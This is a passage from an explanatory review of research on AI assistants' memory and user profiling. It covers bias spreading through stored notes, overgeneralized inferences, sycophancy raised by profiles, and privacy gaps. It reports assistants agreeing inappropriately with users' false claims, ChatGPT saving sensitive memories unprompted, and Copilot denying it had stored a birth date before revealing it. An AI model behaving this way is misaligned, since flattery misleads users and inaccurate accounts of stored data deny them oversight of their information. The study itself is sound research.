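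To see whether bias spread, the researchers ran conversations with anecdotes about one domain at a time and measured bias in the others. Bias rose in 70 per cent of these comparisons, whereas random drift would produce a rise in about half. For example, after anecdotes about unreliable poor people, models often penalized racial minorities more in hiring, even when qualifications were identical. Anecdotes about age, however, often reduced other biases. The researchers suggest that these anecdotes made the models focus on efficiency and pay less attention to traits such as religion.

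Ma and colleagues think memory helps a model build a general discriminatory worldview, but a simpler explanation is also possible. Most of the anecdotes and many of the scenarios are set at work, so a memory search prompted by a hiring decision may return a story about a bad colleague, regardless of which group the story disparages.

The result applies only partly to Ruth's case. It shows that stored text can influence decisions it shouldn't affect, which could also happen with a wrong note about her diet. It doesn't show that one early mistake grows by itself, because the user kept making new prejudiced remarks. The memory also wasn't wrong about the user, since it recorded what the user had said. A closer test would put a single false preference into memory at the start, add nothing more about it, and measure its effect every 20 turns.

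### Tagging and checking memories

Ma and colleagues' remedy uses a second model, the auditor, to check memory entries without access to the rest of the memory. When the auditor suspects bias in an entry, it attaches a warning with the type and direction of the bias, which the assistant reads along with the entry. They describe this in their abstract as a check when memory is written, but in their detailed method the auditor inspects entries after retrieval. The table shows how much bias grew by turn 80.

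| Assistant and memory system | No remedy | Llama 3.2 3B as auditor | DeepSeek-V3.1 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The stronger auditor cut the growth in bias by 43 to 55 per cent, while the weaker one helped little and sometimes made it worse. Bias still grew in every case. A fixed instruction to ignore prejudice was much less effective. With LangMem, it cut the growth by 4 per cent for DeepSeek and 15 per cent for Claude. It often made the assistant overcompensate in favour of marginalized groups, which also counts as bias because the measure includes bias in either direction.

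A check before storage could keep out bad entries. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) asks a model several times whether the source conversation supports a proposed memory, and stores the memory only if the average support score passes a threshold. Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes, but a bad memory will still be stored if the model wrongly judges it to be supported every time.

Such consistent mistakes may be common, since the checkers that Liu and Zhao tested admitted most unsupported memories. Showing the checkers more of the history mainly helped them keep valid memories. Gemma 4 31B went from keeping 58 per cent of valid memories with incomplete citations to keeping 95.5 per cent. Qwen3 30B still admitted 80.8 per cent of unsupported memories, down from 84.6 per cent. That share fell to 76.9 per cent when the model also checked how each memory combined its facts, but there were only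 78 unsupported memories, so the improvement could be due to chance.

When Liu and Zhao made checking stricter by adding more details to confirm, all of them true, the checkers rejected more valid memories. In later tasks, both distorted and missing memories led to worse answers.

### An irrelevant preference in the answer

Even an accurate preference can distort an answer if it is irrelevant to the request. This happened in an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, where a sociable user asked for Valentine's Day gift ideas for their moody cat.

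A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among them. The researchers picked words in the stored preference that have nothing to do with cats, such as "lively", and compared their probabilities with and without the preference. Adding the preference raised these probabilities sharply from close to zero, and the reply shifted towards party suggestions. This single example with hand-picked words illustrates how a preference can influence an answer, but not how often this happens. The researchers attribute this effect to a general tendency of models to reuse words and styles from their context.

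Their benchmark measures the problem more broadly by requiring a model to decide, for each request, whether to ignore a stored preference, use it alongside general advice, or let it determine the answer. The table groups requests by the correct choice and shows how often each model made it.

| | Ignore (%) | Use alongside advice (%) | Let it determine the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
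| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models were this bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences even though they were instructed to judge relevance. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at this. The top three models in the table fit that conclusion, but Qwen doesn't, since it is the smallest model and did worst.

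Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model consider how the user would have worded the request if the preference mattered. Someone who wanted party-themed gifts for a cat would probably have mentioned a party. The method is based on Bayes' rule, as in the flight task:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is what the user might intend, q is the request, m is the memory, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The model ranks the possible intentions separately on each of the two terms on the right, then picks the one with the best combined rank. When requests came with several preferences, GPT-5 originally judged all of them correctly 3 per cent of the time, and RP-Reasoner raised this to 30 per cent.

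Part of the problem is that memory systems give the model irrelevant notes. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that these systems retrieved many entries even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with memories from several areas of a user's life. For the median model, an irrelevant memory influenced the answer in 53 per cent of cases. The rate in everyday use would be much lower, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail.

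Evidence from real users suggests that memory often fails to improve answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Some answers were written with access to a memory profile that the person could edit, and others were written without it.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory (%) | Preferred answer without memory (%) | About the same (%) |
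|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

The researchers selected questions where memory had changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe all questions. Still, because participants could correct their own profiles, false notes are unlikely to explain most of the dissatisfaction. Automated judges chose the answers that used memory considerably more often than the users did, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use such judges to score personalization.

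### The same question with a different profile

A profile can also change a model's answer to a question about someone else. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a psychological test about other people's emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. The correct answer is that he most likely feels joy, but a model with a user profile in its memory may answer pride or relief.

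The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles. In one profile, the advantaged historian holds an endowed chair at an elite university, while the disadvantaged one teaches part-time at three community colleges and rents a mouldy basement. Human reviewers first helped remove nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

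| Model | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Four of these models scored 3 to 5 points lower with a disadvantaged profile than with an advantaged one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, however, adding any profile lowered scores much more than switching between the two kinds. Some of that drop may come from the extra text. When Fang and colleagues put long, unrelated passages before the questions instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69 to 53 per cent, a much larger drop than a profile caused. Extra text is less likely to explain the gap between the two kinds of profile, because the researchers found no significant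 link between profile length and accuracy in the models they checked.

The direction of the bias varied by model. Qwen3 4B did slightly better with disadvantaged profiles. In a second test, about emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse advice than men, while DeepSeek-R1 gave men slightly worse advice. These models are now old, so the size of the gaps may not apply to current ones.

Training on about 500 examples of answers that did not use an irrelevant user profile reduced the gap in two small models. In Gemma 2 2B, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and its overall score on the emotion test rose by 10 points. Its instruction-following score fell by 4 points.

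### When a profile's influence fades

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how profiles affect inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that needs correction. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, replying that the matter is "still debated" would count. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt a model to agree with a particular simulated user, and sent them to 14 models.

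A one-paragraph profile of that user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers then placed 32,000 tokens of conversation between the profile and the message. The first two columns of figures below show the change in inappropriate agreement compared with sending the message alone, and the last shows how much of that change the profile added.

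| Conversation before the message | Without profile | With profile | Added by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +7.0 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics, science and coding | −1.5 | +2.4 | 3.9 |
| Same simulated user | +1.7 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| Different simulated user | +2.2 | +5.0 | 2.8 |

The profile's own effect shrank most after conversation with the same user, but the models still agreed inappropriately more often than after mathematics, science and coding questions (+3.5 against +2.4). The profile may have had less to add because the conversation revealed much of what was in it and encouraged agreement by itself. Distance from the profile could also explain some of the decline, because the profile's effect shrank even after unrelated technical questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider both explanations plausible and don't choose between them.

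Neither explanation involves correcting the profile, which accurately described the simulated user. Neither the technical questions nor the conversations with that user were designed to challenge it. The conversation with a different user came closest to providing conflicting evidence, and the profile still added 2.8 points there.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of inaccurate profiles. A profile of a very different person had no clear effect (+0.35 points), but the messages were written to tempt someone other than the person it described. An inaccurate profile usually describes the right person with a few mistakes, so it could still encourage agreement.

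A profile whose influence has faded can also regain it. Suppose Ruth's profile says that she distrusts doctors. After she spends an afternoon asking the assistant about algebra, the profile may have less influence on its answer to a question about vaccines. If she starts a new conversation the next morning, the assistant may load the same profile just before her first question, where its effect was largest in the experiment.

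## Profiles extracted from real people's chats

Most of the profiles in these experiments describe invented people, and language models usually wrote those people's conversations to reveal something about them. Real users, by contrast, ask for whatever they need that day. Zhang and colleagues used real people's ChatGPT conversations and had human judges assess three steps of personalization: extracting attributes from a user's chats, choosing those relevant to a new request, and using them in a reply.

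### Finding users and judging their attributes

The chats come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. The researchers treated all conversations from one internet address as one user, which is only an approximation. A family sharing a connection would get a single profile, and its members' different tastes would look like one person's contradictions.

The researchers started with 98,334 such users and removed conversations not in English, accounts that kept sending the same template, and people with fewer than three conversations or no more than 15 messages, which left 16,573 users. A language model then screened out those who mainly used ChatGPT as a component of a program or tried to break its rules. The final sample had 47 real users, plus 30 simulated ones from the benchmarks CUPID, PrefEval and PersonaLens.

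Llama 3.3 70B extracted the user's attributes from each history. It described one person, for example, as a parent or guardian who liked Tina Turner's music and "may not be aware of recent news or updates about Tina Turner". Three paid annotators then judged 1,983 attributes from the 77 users. They saw the conversations and the evidence for each attribute, and rated it "makes sense", "maybe" or "doesn't make sense". Compared with simulated conversations, an additional 22 per cent of the attributes from real ones were uncertain or wrong.

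The annotators often disagreed with one another. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for the fact that two people labelling at random would sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

These annotators had a kappa of 0.314, about what two people would score if they agreed on 66 per cent of attributes when chance alone would produce 50 per cent (0.16 / 0.50, or 0.32). Any single label is therefore unreliable. But random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between real and simulated conversations than to create one, so the comparison is more reliable than the individual labels.

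The overall error rate also depends on the extractor. Llama 3.3 70B was already an older model, which the researchers chose partly because the best closed models would have cost too much on very long histories. It was instructed to be exhaustive and encouraged to infer from hints. A stronger model with stricter instructions would probably make fewer unsupported claims, but this extractor ran under the same conditions on both kinds of conversation.

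### Why extractions went wrong

GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had marked uncertain or rejected. In 53.9 per cent, the extractor had overgeneralized, turning narrow evidence into a lasting trait. The translation request that became "is learning French" is one example, and Ruth's note "User is vegetarian" would also count. Another 20.3 per cent lacked evidence in the excerpt. In 16.1 per cent, the extractor mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, it recorded that a user "has five years of marketing experience" from a prompt for a fictional cover letter. A further 6 per cent made sense only as descriptions of the immediate task.

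These shares are approximate. GPT-5.4 was told that overgeneralization was an especially important category, which may have inflated its share, although the only other category described this way received just 6 per cent. Some of the attributes without visible evidence may have had support elsewhere in the history. Also, 357 of the 1,225 came from simulated conversations rather than real chats.

Still, the mistakes are consistent with how people use assistants. People ask them to translate other people's letters, polish a friend's application and write stories, so much of the text in their chats isn't about the user. Models in PersonaMem-v2 had the same difficulty telling someone else's preference from the user's. The extractor's mistakes are also harder to excuse than those in MirageBench, because the extractor's task was to describe the user, while MirageBench's writing tasks lent themselves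 to made-up details.

### A checker trained on human judgments

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch unsupported attributes before a system used them. They gave several large models a prompt that warned against the common mistakes. They also trained RoBERTa, a small text-classification model from 2019, on the annotators' labels, penalizing missed errors more than false alarms. The table converts the published scores into results for 100 attributes, of which about 35 were unsupported.

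| Checker | Unsupported attributes caught (of 35) | Sound attributes flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 40 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 33 | 23 |

The trained checker caught about as many errors as the best large models and raised far fewer false alarms, but it still flagged more than a third of the valid attributes. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed those too, so the researchers sent flagged attributes back to the extractor for revision. In a test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58 per cent to over 90 per cent.

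A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a more useful profile, because an extractor can satisfy a checker by making a claim vaguer or dropping it. "Has asked for a French translation" is less likely to be rejected than "is learning French", but it gives an assistant little information about how to help. The same three annotators also worked on every task in the study, so the checker had probably learned the standards of the people who assessed its results. Other annotators might apply stricter or different standards.

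### What users think of their own profiles

The annotators could judge whether a conversation supported an attribute, but not whether the attribute was true. For example, someone who asks for a single translation may be learning French, but only that user knows. Several studies in 2026 asked users about themselves.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users each rated about twelve inferences, half that they picked themselves and half that the tool had scored as most sensitive. They rated 77.2 per cent of the 215 inferences accurate and 7 per cent neutral, which leaves about 16 per cent inaccurate. They found 22 (10.2 per cent) both inaccurate and uncomfortable.

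The mistakes participants described resemble those in WildChat. One person had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another found that the tool had attached someone else's name to them. A third objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request ("I only asked you one time").

In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) tested how accurately ChatGPT describes its users. Fifteen paying users in Japan asked it to describe them under 18 headings, separating what they had told it from what it had inferred. The users scored each item's correctness from 1 to 6. With GPT-5.2 Thinking, 76 per cent of the supposed facts and 72 per cent of the inferences scored 5 or 6. The small gap is worrying, because facts that users had stated should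 nearly always be right. For example, the model gave ten users' names as facts, but only six of those scored 5 or 6.

Oddly, the model declined to infer a place of origin for seven of the 15 users but never declined to infer personality, values or an overall profile. For seven users, it inferred a personality despite listing no stated facts about it. Its confidence ratings were somewhat informative, correlating at 0.41 with users' scores for its inferences. People who used ChatGPT on more days of the week did not get more accurate profiles, but nearly all the participants used it almost daily, so the study had little chance of detecting an improvement.

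These results look better than the 58 per cent acceptance rate for WildChat, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. They may look better partly because users can confirm a lucky guess that an annotator would reject for lack of evidence.

Users can also misjudge themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), 20 employees compared their own ratings of how they communicate with ratings a model had inferred from their meetings and group chats. Agreement was moderate, and the model tended to score people too highly on socially desirable traits. Some participants changed their own ratings after reading the evidence. They may have learned something about themselves or just been swayed by the model's ratings, and a simple accuracy score can't distinguish the two.

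In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and a model then predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. Its predictions matched their answers moderately well, though it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants complained that it gave too much weight to whatever they had happened to mention. Despite these errors, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

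### Which attributes matter to a request

Zhang and colleagues then paired the WildChat users' attributes with 41 new requests, making 3,969 pairs. Annotators and five models labelled whether the attribute in each pair should affect the reply. The annotators labelled about 20 per cent of the pairs "yes", and the models labelled between 40 and 60 per cent "yes". The paper describes this as 20 to 40 per cent more, meaning percentage points, while Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), a summary by the same research group, describes it as two to three times as many.

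The models found most of the attributes that people considered relevant, but also selected many that people didn't. People agreed with only 37 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's selections, the highest share for any model. The models agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) much more than they agreed with people (0.30), so taking a vote among several models wouldn't solve the problem. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.43.

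Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question. People and models were given the same instruction, to answer yes if an attribute would change the reply "in ANY way". Qwen3-4B, a small model, applied this almost without limit. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, it marked the attribute "a creative individual" as relevant because creative people might like more examples. People seem to have read the instruction more sensibly. After Qwen3-4B was trained on their majority votes, its reasoning was that a basic definition should stay the same for everyone.

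Training raised the share of the model's selections that people agreed with from 27 to 61 per cent, but lowered the share of relevant attributes the model found from 94 to 67 per cent. Its overall accuracy reached 87 per cent, only about 5 points higher than a model would score by always answering no.

### Whether people prefer the personalized reply

In the last step, the models received only attributes that people had judged relevant, which was the best input available. Annotators compared each personalized reply with a generic one on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized). They rated the personalized reply as no better in 54.6 per cent of cases, including ties. The average rating was slightly above the neutral 3, so personalization helped a little overall.

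| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every model judge rated personalization more favourably than people did. Llama's ratings were the most favourable by far, yet they correlated most strongly with people's, so a judge can overstate the benefit and still rank replies fairly well. The low correlations are partly due to the task, since the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33.

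Several open models gave higher marks to replies that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...". People were nearly indifferent to such phrases, and Claude marked them down. A benchmark that requires a reply to mention a preference, as RealPref's awareness scale does, may therefore reward something users don't care about.

The annotators were again judging replies on behalf of strangers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged replies to their own questions. It also found no general advantage for memory, but the results differed greatly between models. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's reply with memory in 48.1 per cent of comparisons and its reply without memory in 36.5 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 30.7 and 59.5 per cent. Whether personalization helps evidently depends on how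 a model uses its memory.

When ten participants in that study repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same reply as before 68 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore tested model judges only on clear preferences. GPT-5.2 matched 58.1 per cent of these, barely better than the 55 per cent it would have got by always choosing the reply without memory.

In *PRISM-X*, a much larger experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people like models adapted to them and whether simulated users can stand in for real people. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who, two years earlier, had rated chatbot replies and briefly described how they wanted an AI to behave. When shown their old descriptions, 92 per cent agreed that they still applied. Such broad wishes may last longer than the specific tastes in HorizonBench's survey, though it is also easy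 to agree with something one wrote earlier.

Each participant compared opening replies from four systems without knowing which was which. They chose the model trained on their own past ratings 31.8 per cent of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 per cent, and the unmodified model 22 per cent. A model given a written description of the user, much like an assistant with stored memory, came last with 17.7 per cent. This was largely because its replies were shorter, so the result isn't strong evidence against written profiles. Most of the benefit of training came from learning what people in general like, and tailoring to the individual added little.

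Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's background, values and stated wishes. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four systems in the same overall order as the real participants. When they read the participants' conversations instead, they swapped the top two systems, which were close together. They were much worse at predicting individuals, picking the real person's favourite system 32.3 per cent of the time after their own conversations and 40.1 per cent after reading that person's, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings, collected in the same session, agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. A developer could use such simulations to rank systems roughly, but not to find out whether an assistant has understood a particular user.

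## What profiling from conversation means for privacy

The WildChat profiles were made only for research, but commercial assistants keep and act on profiles of their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about real people.

The researchers obtained the memories from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their chat histories under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and donated them. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. ChatGPT saved each memory by calling a separate tool, which left a record in the history. The researchers searched for these records and traced each one to the message before it. They found memories for 65 of the 80 users, with about 32 per person.

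### What ChatGPT had saved

Only 84 of the memories (4 per cent) followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96 per cent unprompted, which OpenAI's policy allows when a detail might be useful later. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because the researchers searched for trigger words and the examples they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

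GPT-4o then labelled the contents and found information in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, in 7 per cent of memories. Health was the most common category, and 54 per cent of participants had at least one sensitive memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive details unless the user asked. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 144 memories, so even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters, about 60 sensitive memories would have been saved without a request. These counts are approximate because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's privacy labels only 74 per cent of the time.

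Fifty-two per cent of the memories described something psychological. One recorded that a user had "been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". But the category is broad. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological memories recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, so a preference for short answers would presumably count.

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in what users said, but that figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or in earlier memories. When the researchers compared memories only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63 per cent. Counting earlier memories as support is partly circular, because a mistaken memory then counts as support for any later memory that repeats it. Shared words are also weak evidence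 that a memory is true. The false note about Ruth would score well because she did use the word "vegetarian".

A separate check is more useful. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the history, and rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. The last two groups amount to about three memories for the average user, although some of the unsupported ones came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", saved after someone asked for "bands like Nirvana". That guess is probably right, but a similar guess based on the request for a vegetarian recipe was wrong.

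### What the memory page leaves out

The donated histories showed what ChatGPT had saved but not what its users could see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) compared the two in five assistants during June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes ranging from a favourite food to a passport number, and revealed each person's attributes to every assistant over about 13 ordinary conversations. They chose plausible but rare values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.

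The researchers then deleted the chat history, left the stored memory in place, and looked for the attributes in three ways. They read the memory page that users can see, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately, in the form "Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly." The table gives the percentage of attributes that appeared at least once. Some figures are calculated from the published gaps and averages.

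| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 | 31 | 71 | 81 |
| Replika | 39 | 42 | 48 | 59 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18 | 35 | 40 |
| Gemini | 0 | 17 | 30 | 34 |
| Claude | 25 | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Average | 21 | 23 | 42 | 49 |

The memory pages showed about half as many attributes as the specific questions revealed, a gap the paper describes as 20 per cent, meaning percentage points. The gap varied greatly between products. Claude had none, while Copilot and Gemini showed nothing on a memory page but could still answer questions about roughly a third of the attributes.

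Asking a chatbot what it has stored about a user is also unreliable. ChatGPT's answers to specific questions included 71 per cent of the attributes at least once, but only 35 per cent of the individual answers contained the right value. In one exchange, Copilot first answered that it had not stored a birth date, then gave the date when the researchers rephrased the request.

A user can't correct an entry without knowing that it exists, and false entries are especially hard to find. The specific questions worked because the researchers had a list of 83 things to ask about. Ruth could list true facts about herself, but not every false entry an assistant might hold. The audit has the same limitation because it searched only for planted attributes. It measured how much true information the assistants held, but not how much false information they had generated.

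Some of the hidden information may have been left over from the deleted chats. When Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the stored memory and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7 per cent of its answers to specific questions. Copilot's rate hardly changed, from 24.8 to 23.8 per cent, while Claude's fell from 10.1 to 0.6 and Gemini's from 10.3 to zero. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, so 48 hours may have been too short a wait, and the experiment doesn't show whether deletion eventually takes effect.

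Stored information can also reach other people. Gemini was the only assistant in the audit that could send emails by itself. When the researchers used prompts designed to draw on its memory, it included 59 of the 83 attributes at least once in emails to an outside recipient. None of those attributes had come up in the conversation that produced the email.

### How much one conversation gives away

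An assistant without memory can still learn a lot about a user in one conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 simulated users whose profiles came from a US national health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each user, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default, and GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that hadn't seen the profile. After about 12 user messages, GPT-5.4 read the transcript and ranked up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

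The model's first guess was right for an average of 33 per cent of the attributes, or about seven of the 21. At least one of its three guesses was right for 40 per cent. It offered guesses for only nine attributes in a typical conversation, but its first guess for those was right 76.5 per cent of the time. In the most revealing conversation, the three guesses included the right answer for 15 attributes of a 43-year-old medical practitioner, including her marital status, her degree and her diagnoses of anxiety and depression. Users in serious distress revealed no more than other users, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more than shorter ones.

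Accuracy on the first guess is a better guide than accuracy over three guesses, because three guesses can cover every possible value of some attributes, such as the survey's three levels of distress. The results also aren't compared with guesses made without reading the conversation. GPT-5.4 was right about sexual orientation in 93 per cent of the conversations where it offered a guess, but guessing "straight" for every participant in a national survey would probably be about as accurate.

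Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned about inferences that users don't expect, but their figures combine these with things users said outright. Their simulated users also revealed a different mix of information from that in transcripts of real counselling sessions. The total number of attributes was almost the same (9.0 and 9.1), but the simulated users revealed far more about their mental health and far less about themselves in general. The severity of their depression was revealed in 86 per cent of simulated conversations and 27 per cent of real sessions, while their sex was revealed in 25 per cent of simulated conversations and 86 per cent of real sessions.

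LifeSim's assistants, by contrast, did little better than chance at judging whether a user was high or low on traits such as conflict avoidance. The two tests measure different things, but a conversation about someone's troubles evidently reveals their circumstances more readily than their stable preferences. A system can therefore have a lot of sensitive information about a person and still personalize poorly.

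Users could try to reveal less. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite messages before sending, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, annotators judged that nearly all the rewrites disclosed less and that about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. Rewriting should prevent a system from storing personal facts that users would otherwise have stated outright. It is less effective against inference, because someone who asks about quitting cannabis, then about withdrawal, then about sleeping without it still gives a fairly clear picture of their situation.

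### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues studied 18 ChatGPT users, who mostly reacted with curiosity to the inferences about them. The users rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they hadn't expected them. Inferences they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but had expected. One participant, seeing an inference that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't realized that her earlier conversations could lead to it.

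Participants considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not worth the system knowing, so accuracy alone didn't make an inference acceptable. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another was uneasy, given the political climate, that the system had accurately inferred something about gender identity from legal records.

Who would use the inference made the largest difference. The table gives average comfort out of 5.

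| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants had chosen to deal with OpenAI and felt they got something in return, unlike with advertisers. Many also objected when the system used text they had shared for another reason, such as a class assignment that it treated as a sign of a lasting interest.

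They wanted different controls for different problems, which a single switch for turning memory on or off doesn't provide. When an inference was wrong, they wanted to be able to reply and say so. When it was correct but they would rather keep it private, some accepted its existence as long as nobody else could use it. They also wanted details that were useful for one task to expire afterwards, and to approve any transfer to another company.

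The participants were all in the United States, knew AI well and were willing to load their chat histories into a research tool, so they were probably less worried about privacy than most people. They were also reacting to the researchers' inferences, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers.

### Whether better accuracy would help

A profile can harm someone by being right about something they didn't want known, or by being wrong and treated as true. Of the 215 inferences that these participants rated, 15 were accurate but uncomfortable, and 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that improving accuracy would do more than replace the second harm with the first.

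Participants rated 166 inferences accurate and about 34 inaccurate, and were neutral about the other 15. They were uncomfortable with 9 per cent of the accurate inferences (about 15) and 65 per cent of the inaccurate ones (about 22), or about 37 in total. If a better model replaced all 34 mistakes with correct inferences, and participants were uncomfortable with these as often as with the other correct ones, the total would fall by about half, to 18, all of them accurate.

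However, a better model would probably also infer more. If it drew twice as many correct inferences about each person, the number of unwanted ones would double to 36, and the total would be almost back where it started. So making fewer mistakes reduces the harm from wrong inferences with little increase in exposure, but inferring more about each user increases exposure even if every inference is correct.

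Counting inferences also ignores how serious they are. A correct inference about gender identity could harm a user more than ten mistakes about diet if someone misused it. As profiles become more reliable, the remaining mistakes may become more harmful, because people who rely on a usually accurate profile have less reason to question a wrong entry.

Progress so far seems to include both kinds of improvement. According to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the company's memory system improved in factual recall from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and in adherence to users' preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. Better recall saves users from repeating themselves, but it also keeps more of what they have said available to the system. Neither figure measures how often the system keeps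 something a user would want it to forget.

### Legal rights over an inference

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes information that is false or that the person didn't supply. The same article defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, preferences or behaviour. By this definition, an assistant that works out what a user likes to eat is profiling them.

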